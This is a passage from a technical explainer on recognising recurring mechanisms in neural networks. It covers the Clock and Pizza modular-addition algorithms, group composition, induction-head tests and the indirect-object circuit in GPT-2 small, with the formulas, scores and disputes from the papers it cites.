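| Weight property, such as a pattern in $W_QW_K^T$ | One step of an algorithm | Whether the step's inputs occur and later parts use its result |

No single row is enough to show that two models use the same algorithm, which takes evidence from weights, activations and interventions together for each step. For copied code, a match on one long enough byte pattern establishes all five grades, because identical instructions do the same thing.

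### Modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic show how hard the grades are to separate in practice. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which gave the two inputs equal weight whatever they were.

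Both models arranged the numbers in circles, placing $a$ at $(\cos w_ka, \sin w_ka)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/59$. The whole number $k$, the frequency, determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie, and each model used several frequencies. An earlier analysis by Nanda and colleagues had found that a network like Model B adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb - \sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

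Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply the inputs, which attention makes possible. Model A could not easily multiply them, and they concluded that it used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which works from the midpoint of the two points.

A clock face shows why the midpoint is informative. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies close to the edge, on a line through the centre at 15° from the top. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line, but much closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and every other pair with that sum has its midpoint on this line. The network can find the line using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums differ. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite each other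 on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The two algorithms predict different scores, or logits, for a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}} = \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The additional factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues restricted Model A to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's logit varies for reasons other than the difference between $a$ and $b$. Model A scored 0.17, as expected for a Pizza, and Model B scored 0.85.

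A signature that tested only for correct sums, or for numbers arranged in a circle, would have given both models the same label. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and some may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met their strict test for circular embeddings. They did not explain most of the non-circular solutions.

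Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together single it out. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They compare the versions to programs that search a graph in the same order but store the nodes still to be visited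 in different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They took one Clock model and one Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons that shared a frequency. In both models, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the Pizza algorithm rather than the circle a Clock would produce. Across 703 trained networks, the neurons in both types were usually most active when the two numbers lay close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had considered characteristic of the Pizza.

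This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a representation, but it does not by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues found such different logits and gradients. A shared representation at one layer is also a weaker finding than a shared algorithm throughout. Whether a library should have one entry or two depends on how the explanation will be used. One entry is enough to say roughly how a network adds, but an analyst who wants to predict which sums the network is least confident about also needs to know how strongly its logits depend on the difference between the inputs.

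Networks can also follow the same algorithm and look dissimilar. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random starting point determines which frequencies it adopts. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained the same way on addition modulo 31 from different starting points had logits that correlated at only 0.446. Their hidden layers had a similarity of 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and size. Differences in frequency probably account for much of this dissimilarity, and a signature based on correlated activity could easily miss the match.

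A better signature treats the frequency as unknown and searches for it. *Assign and Add* (2026) used a formula from earlier theoretical work to recognise modular addition inside a model trained on a larger task. One neuron's inputs matched the formula almost perfectly at frequency 11. This supports the match for one step, but the complete algorithm also needs the right steps before and after it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) checked two steps in models that generate an image of the answer. It found the separate sines and cosines of each input after attention, and their products in the next layer.

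### Group composition

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set of operations in which performing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group called $S_5$, where the order of the operations matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two elements of a group, $a$ and $b$, and predict their combination $ab$.

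They proposed that the networks use representations, in the mathematical sense of the word. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. According to their account, a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in its MLP to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

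where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the Clock's cosine.

Each group has a fixed list of basic representations from which all others can be built. For $S_5$, the "sign" representation is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 7 of the 128 neurons corresponded to the sign representation, 119 to the standard representation, and 2 were never active. The two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Ablating the standard representation of $ab$ in the MLP raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.80 expected from guessing.

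Chughtai and colleagues tested MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starting points for each, and found the predicted structure every time. But the networks did not all learn the same representations. Across 50 runs on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations were the most common, others appeared in some runs, and the 6-dimensional representation never appeared. Networks typically learned two representations, though the number varied. They considered this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which networks learn the same features and circuits.

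If they were right, a library could cover all these networks with one general entry and a test for each basic representation. That is feasible for groups because mathematicians can list every basic representation in advance, but nobody has such a list for language.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for $S_5$ and for $S_6$, the rearrangements of six items, and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values. One kind of neuron, for example, adds a number that depends on the left rearrangement to one that depends on the right. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement sends item 1 to position 5. A positive sum activates the neuron, which rules out that outcome. Enough such neurons, covering different items and positions, identify the answer without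 multiplying any matrices. The sets of rearrangements that these neurons distinguish are cosets.

The earlier ablations could not easily have revealed this. Whether a rearrangement sends item 1 to position 5 is a linear function of the entries in its standard matrix, plus a constant, so removing the standard representation also removes the information that the coset neurons provide. The ablations correctly showed that the network depends on that information, but they would have done the same damage to either algorithm.

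The two disputes point to opposite errors a recognition library could make. Separate entries for the Clock and the Pizza could cause missed matches if McCracken and colleagues are right. If Stander and colleagues are right, the matrix-multiplication entry caused false matches in $S_5$ and $S_6$, even though it had passed tests on weights, activations and ablations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a more unified account and checked it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to derive a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. An explanation that misses much of the mechanism generally gives a weaker guarantee or takes more computation to verify.

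## Recognising induction heads and other known attention heads

The induction circuit is the mechanism in language models most like a standard library function. It predicts that repeated text will continue as it did before. Researchers have found it in transformers of many sizes and families, and they can test every attention head in a model for it with a few short runs.

### How an induction circuit works

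One attention head cannot continue a repeated phrase alone. Its attention from one position to another depends only on the residual stream at those two positions. To continue the phrase, the head has to select a token based on the token before it, so a head in an earlier layer must already have written information about the preceding token to that position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give this as the reason one-layer transformers have no induction heads.

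Suppose a model is reading A B C D A B C D, where each letter stands for a random token, and has just reached the second B, at position 6.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3, where the first C stands, it adds a vector recording that the token before was B.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 computes its query from the current token, B. Its key at position 3 comes from the record that the previous-token head left. The two match, so the head attends to position 3.
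3. The induction head copies the token at position 3 and so raises the logit of C.

The stream at position 3 has to hold both C and the record of B and keep them separate. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how two-layer transformers do this. The previous-token head writes its record into a separate subspace, and the induction head's query and key weights translate it back for comparison with the current token.

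### A test on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens help to prevent false matches, because on ordinary text a head that ignored the repetition would often attend to the right token just by attending to words likely to come next.

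Let $\alpha_{t,s}$ be the attention a head pays from position $t$ to position $s$. For a block of $L$ random tokens that appears twice, the three usual scores are averages over the second block:

$$\text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L}\alpha_{t,\,t-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L}\alpha_{t,\,t-L}$$

$$\text{induction} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L}\alpha_{t,\,t-L+1}$$

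In the example, $L = 4$ and the second B is at $t = 6$:

| Score | Position it looks at | From position 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $t-1$ | 5, the second A |
| Duplicate-token | $t-L$ | 2, the first B |
| Induction | $t-L+1$ | 3, the first C |

Suppose a head at position 6 divides its attention over positions 1 to 6 as 0.05, 0.03, 0.80, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04. This position then contributes 0.06 to the head's previous-token average, 0.03 to its duplicate-token average and 0.80 to its induction average. A head that spread its attention evenly would get 0.17 on all three, so real tests use longer sequences, where such a head would score much lower.

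Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. They began each sequence with a start-of-sequence token, because without one some heads that did prefix matching on real text got oddly low scores. Off-by-one errors are easy to make in such a test. They corrected the wording of their definition six months after publication, but their description of the scoring procedure still refers to the token *before* the earlier occurrence, which in the example would be position 1.

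The definition requires copying as well as prefix matching. The copying test converts each head's output directly into changes in the logits. It then compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sample.

### What the test costs and where to set the threshold

The prefix-matching test uses ten sequences of 101 tokens, about 1,000 tokens in total, and the same runs supply the attention patterns of every head. Ablation takes far more computation. Olsson and colleagues evaluated each ablated head on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, about 5 million tokens per head, and only for their small models. They estimate that the computation needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model eight times as large has about twice as many heads, and each ablation takes eight times as much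 computation, so ablating every head takes about 16 times as much.

The scores form a continuum, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses selectivity, which compares a head's attention to the target positions with an even spread:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that gives the target a fifth of its attention has a score of $0.2 \times 255 = 51$. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its score is at least 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit if its score is at least 100.

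Another team could not simply copy these thresholds. Xu also reports previous-token selectivities above a million, although the formula has a maximum of 255 for a sequence of that length. The code presumably divides by the head's actual attention to other positions, which can be tiny.

The threshold of 50 came from ablations on Pythia-410M, where removing every head above it reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. Xu then checked it on three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The heads above 50 accounted for 94%, 95% and 100% of the ablation effect. Pythia 1B had only three heads above 50, and the full circuit had six heads at a threshold of 30.

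Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The test sequences contain the pair A B only once among random filler, and before any ablation the three models predicted B correctly in 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% of cases. With 2,000 sequences, the result for OLMo 1B depends on about 20 correct predictions.

Setting a threshold takes less work if it is based on how heads score on a meaningless test. For each model, Xu computed selectivity for a random target position 500 times and took the 99th percentile as the noise level. The share of heads whose induction selectivity exceeded this level ranged from 4.7% in OLMo 1B to 27.3% in OLMoE. A threshold of 2 was above the noise in all five models checked, and it kept every head that scored 10 or more while leaving 21% to 38% of heads for further tests. A library could use such a low threshold to choose candidates for ablation. If it attached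 labels without further checks, it would need a threshold closer to 50 to avoid false matches, which is also why FLIRT leaves out functions with too few distinctive bytes.

Many heads also attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. In the models where this is most common, Xu found that at least 70% of heads attended most strongly to the first token. A recognition program therefore has to run every test on every head and allow more than one label, because keeping only the highest-scoring label would record some induction heads only as sinks.

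### Tests on the weights alone

A program can also look for copying without running the model. Multiply the matrix that gives each token its starting vector ($W_E$), the weights that determine what the head takes and writes ($W_VW_O$, the OV matrix), and the matrix that converts the stream to logits ($W_U$). Ignoring normalisation and later layers, row $i$ and column $j$ of the product $W_EW_VW_OW_U$ show how much attending to token $i$ raises the logit of token $j$. A copying head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal. The usual summary uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the product:

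$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

Here are three heads in a model with a vocabulary of two tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left has eigenvalues 4 and 2, so its score is 1, and the head does copy. The middle one has eigenvalues 3 and −3 and correctly scores 0, because attending to either token raises only the other token's logit. The one on the right has the eigenvalue 1 twice and also scores 1, yet attending to the first token raises the second token's logit three times as much as its own. A high score can therefore be a false match. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that the eigenvalue score correlated well with their copying test on random tokens.

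An induction head must also read what a previous-token head wrote. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for such connections in 2021. Let $M = W_VW_O$ describe what the earlier head writes, and let $N = W_KW_Q^T$ describe how the later head uses its keys:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert MN \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\,\lVert N \rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes strongly in directions that the later head's keys read strongly.

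In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that a few strong directions can dominate this score. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, and a head writes to the first with strength 10 and to the second with strength 1. A later head that reads the first and third numbers equally has a composition score of 0.70 with it, while one that reads the second and third equally has a score of 0.07, even though each shares exactly one dimension with the earlier head.

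The projection kernel ignores strength and measures only how far the two subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning everything the earlier head can write, and those of $U'$ do the same for everything the later head's keys can read, then

$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^TU' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the closest pairs of directions in the two subspaces. Both of the pairs above have a PK of 1. In GPT-2 small, each head reads and writes 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the kernel can range from 0 to 64. Random subspaces of that size overlap by $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average, so a PK of 5 would mean nothing. The kernel has the opposite weakness to the composition score, since it gives a direction in which a head writes almost nothing the same weight as the head's strongest one.

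Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried both measures on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The kernel was high only for the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for one of these pairs but low for the other, and it was relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank head pairs similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among the pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones a library would report, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The kernel was high between known previous-token heads and induction heads, but it was also high between many later heads and one layer 4 head that passes information along largely unchanged. A strong connection therefore shows that one head can pass information to another, but an attention pattern is needed to identify that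 information.

To judge the measures on larger circuits, Yamagiwa and colleagues used heads with known roles in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. The kernel reproduced the known connections more clearly than earlier measures did in three models with different architectures (GPT-2 small, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct). For GPT-2 small, though, some of the reference labels came from attention scores. The researchers labelled additional heads as previous-token or induction heads if those heads ranked in the top ten on these scores, and they replaced one published duplicate-token head with another that scored higher. The comparison therefore partly tests whether a measure based on weights agrees with one based on attention, without an independent standard for either.

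### How the tests fare in other models

Even a new random seed can move a mechanism to different heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, and the model used different heads each time. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. A library therefore has to store a test to run on every head, since an address such as "layer 4, head 4" is useless in another model.

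Mamba has no attention patterns, so none of the scores above applies to it. In its induction circuit, information about the B at position 2 often enters the layer's running state only at position 3, together with information about C. Wang and colleagues traced this one-position delay to a local convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it just before the layer updates its state. A signature for Mamba would have to be based on the running state instead of attention.

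Multi-head latent attention, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced to save memory, is a smaller change. The layer compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector, and all its heads build their keys and values from that vector, while a separate part of each key encodes the position. The heads still produce attention patterns, so the behavioural test works as before, but the weight tests have to change because $W_QW_K^T$ no longer describes the whole attention score.

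S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 24 layers. They labelled five of its 192 heads as induction heads, all in layer 12, and suggested that the shared compressed vector causes induction heads to form in the same layer. One model is too little evidence for that explanation, and induction heads also cluster by layer in ordinary transformers. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small models without MLPs, and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs.

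The labels are also uncertain. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.95 or more for the model's best previous-token heads. S and colleagues measured these scores on 50 short passages from simple stories, which may contain few repeated phrases to continue, and they did not ablate the heads. Running the model on repeated random tokens would be an easy way to check the labels.

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared attention heads across 67 models. For each head, they computed its share of the model's total attention, weighted by the size of the head's output. Because heads in different models have no natural one-to-one match, they grouped each model's heads into ten bands by depth and correlated the bands.

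| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and a version trained from it | 0.99 |
| Same family, different size or version | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different family | 0.82 |
| Different architecture | 0.37 |

The 0.99 figure supports using a base model's labels as a starting point for its fine-tuned versions. It does not show that every head kept its function, because two heads in the same band could swap functions without changing the result. Maiorca and colleagues got a different result from the same comparison when they added up the attention that all heads pay to each part of a text. One model's totals then correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others, including models with other architectures. Language models apparently attend to much the same parts of a text but distribute that attention differently among their heads.

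### What the label "induction head" leaves out

Even in a two-layer model, the textbook description of an induction head is incomplete. Scherlis replaced heads' attention scores with idealised ones and used the model's loss to measure how much of each head's contribution remained. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the textbook pattern of attention to exact matches, with the first token as a fallback, recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match the last two tokens instead of just one recovered another 10%.

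Larger models have a second kind of induction head, which *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls a concept induction head. The paper gives the example of "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word appears again, a token-level induction head copies these tokens one at a time. A model tends to store a word's meaning at its last token, so a concept induction head attends directly to "wing" and copies the word as a unit.

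To find them, they gave models a string of random tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", followed by the same random tokens and "w". In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token before "w" in the original and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted version. If $c_2$ is the second token of the word, here "ax", the head's concept copying score is the average over 1,024 names and phrases of

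$$P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted text with the head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted text})$$

At the point of insertion, "w" is the next token and "ax" is the one after it. A head that copies a single token should raise the probability of "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" is probably copying the whole word. To score token copying, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. In all four models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, few of the heads that scored highest for token copying also scored highest for word copying.

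They next replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing token-level heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation largely intact. Removing concept heads impaired its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not to copy verbatim. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied word for word. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as shorter code that did the same thing. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and weaker for single-token words.

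The standard induction test can't detect this second route because it uses random tokens, which don't form words. From the position before "waxwing", the test measures attention to "w", while a concept head attends two tokens further on. The test is also an imperfect measure of token-level copying. In Llama-2-7b, the attention score correlated with the causal score at 0.63, so some heads attended to the right token without doing much to copy it, or the reverse. Ablation can also mislead. Removing either set of heads didn't affect the copying of English words, because the other set could do the task, so ablation tests on that task alone would have suggested that neither set mattered.

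Some heads fit neither label neatly. Head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token copying score, but it also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, so a label that is correct at one checkpoint can be wrong at a later one.

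An attention pattern can also recur in many models while having little effect in any of them. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied pattern completion, where the model has to continue AAABAAA with B. They identified a group of heads in Llama-3.1-70B that attend mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, and used the group's average pattern as a template. Across 17 models, an average of 47% of heads matched the template at a correlation of 0.5 or more, so many that a match is weak evidence about any one head. When they used a program to group each model's heads without the template, a similar pattern appeared in all 17.

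Yet removing these heads did less damage than removing random ones. Llama-3.1-70B still solved 63.5% of the problems without the 800 heads closest to the template, down from 71.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. A second template, for heads that attend to repeated symbols, picked out heads whose removal did more damage than removing random ones. Pinier and colleagues had found both templates in the same way, and only the ablations showed this difference between them.

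Whether a known head matters can also depend on the model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". Removing heads that matched known attention patterns changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
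|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Heads that attend to the correct name probably contribute to the answer in OLMoE, since removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads from the same layers, which lowered it by only 0.5 points on average. In OLMo 1B, the evidence is weaker because removing random heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average and the effect varied a lot. In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose when Xu removed the name-attending heads, and Xu concludes that earlier layers have already computed the answer. All three models have previous-token heads that pass the same attention test, but Pythia 1B depends on them for this task, while the other two are more accurate without them.

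## Recognising whole circuits

A label on a single head gives little information about what the model uses that head for. An entry for a whole circuit would supply this by storing the role of each component, the connections between components, the task they are used for, and a causal check that the model depends on them.

The best-studied candidate for such an entry is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model performs indirect-object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

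### An entry for the indirect-object circuit

The entry starts with the task because the task defines when the circuit should be active. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

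The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class of head | Active at | What the heads do | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" | Induction heads |
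| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat | S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that "John" is a repeat | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" | Name movers |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Output |
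| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Output |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | Output |

Each role in a circuit needs its own test. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through each head's OV matrix and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. All three name movers passed in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

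To test the connections, the researchers developed path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along the direct route to the heads they were studying. If the logit difference fell, information on that route mattered. Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, lowered it when patched along the route to the name movers' queries.

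The causal check for the whole circuit replaces all activations outside the circuit with their averages over the sentences with three names. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post, gives the circuit's reported score on this check as 87% of the logit difference. The post describes six ways in which such experiments vary, and according to its summary, the circuit is much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. The 87% score would therefore be useless in a library without the exact ablation method used to measure it.

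The entry is also incomplete, because Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The backup name movers also hide part of the damage from ablating the ordinary name movers, because they take over when those are gone.

### Matching roles and connections

One way to look for this circuit in a new model is to run each role test on every head, then use path patching to check that the candidates are connected as the entry specifies. Two early studies did roughly this, mostly in closely related models.

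*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found all the components of the original circuit, but one role had changed. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names and lower the score of the correct one, which may hedge the prediction. GPT-2 Medium has a negative head that attends only to the second mention of the subject, so it lowers the score of the wrong name and improves performance. This head was the most important in the circuit, but a signature that required negative name movers to hurt performance would not have matched it.

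Merullo and colleagues then looked for the circuit in a different task. The model is given a prompt listing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to output the colour of the pencil. They ranked heads by importance at each stage of the path patching and kept the top 2%. The two tasks shared 25 of the resulting 32 heads (78%). The main difference was that the colour task used three "content gatherer" heads, which direct the mover heads' attention to what should be copied, instead of the name task's S-inhibition heads, which reduce their attention to what should be ignored.

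Merullo and colleagues also had stronger evidence of reuse than this overlap, which could simply mean that both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave as it does for names, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the account of the name circuit. However, in GPT-2 small, a published circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year has essentially no heads or behaviours in common with the name circuit.

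In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They counted a head as filling a role if it scored above 10% on the role's test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. For each connection, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the same destination. These ratios were generally above 50% and stayed stable once the circuit formed. For the final step, which copies the name, they were above 70%.

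The heads themselves were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Pythia-160M's circuit also had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models' circuits did, so the entry would have to mark some roles as optional. All these models came from one family and had the same training data, so they were an easy test of recurrence.

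Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE was harder, because the models differ in architecture or training data. Removing the five strongest candidate S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy on the name task by 33 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 32 in OLMo 1B. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 4.4 and 6.6 points on average. In OLMoE, removing the candidates cut the model's margin for the right name (the logit difference) from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly changed accuracy, so a check on accuracy alone would have rejected the match.

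Testing one role at a time can also mislead. In Pythia 1B, the heads that attend to the correct name had seemed dispensable when tested alone, but when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition candidates, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6% and the model tended to give the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Presumably each group can partly compensate for the other.

Xu extended the comparison to three more tasks, for a total of 12 combinations of task and model. No two combinations had both the same most important attention pattern and a similar effect size. This is evidence against a library that stores one fixed set of roles per task, though it comes from a single set of experiments with one unexplained result. In Xu's setup, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in only 57% of sentences, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the prompts or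 the scoring must differ in a way that affects the result.

Differences like these can arise even when the architecture and data are the same. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the attention scores of heads in models trained from different random starting points. It finds the least agreement in the middle layers, where Merullo and colleagues intervened. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer.

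### Rerunning automated discovery

The alternative is to give the new model the same task, use a program to find the parts that matter, and compare the result with the stored circuit. ACDC, an early program for this, tests one connection at a time. It replaces what the connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink, and measures the change in output. Each test requires another forward pass, or run of the model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections even if we count only pairs of heads in different layers.

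Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, start with two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, to record what each connection, or edge, carries. A backward pass then calculates how sensitive the output measure $L$, such as the logit difference, is to a small change in each of those values. The estimated effect of corrupting edge $e$ is

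$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

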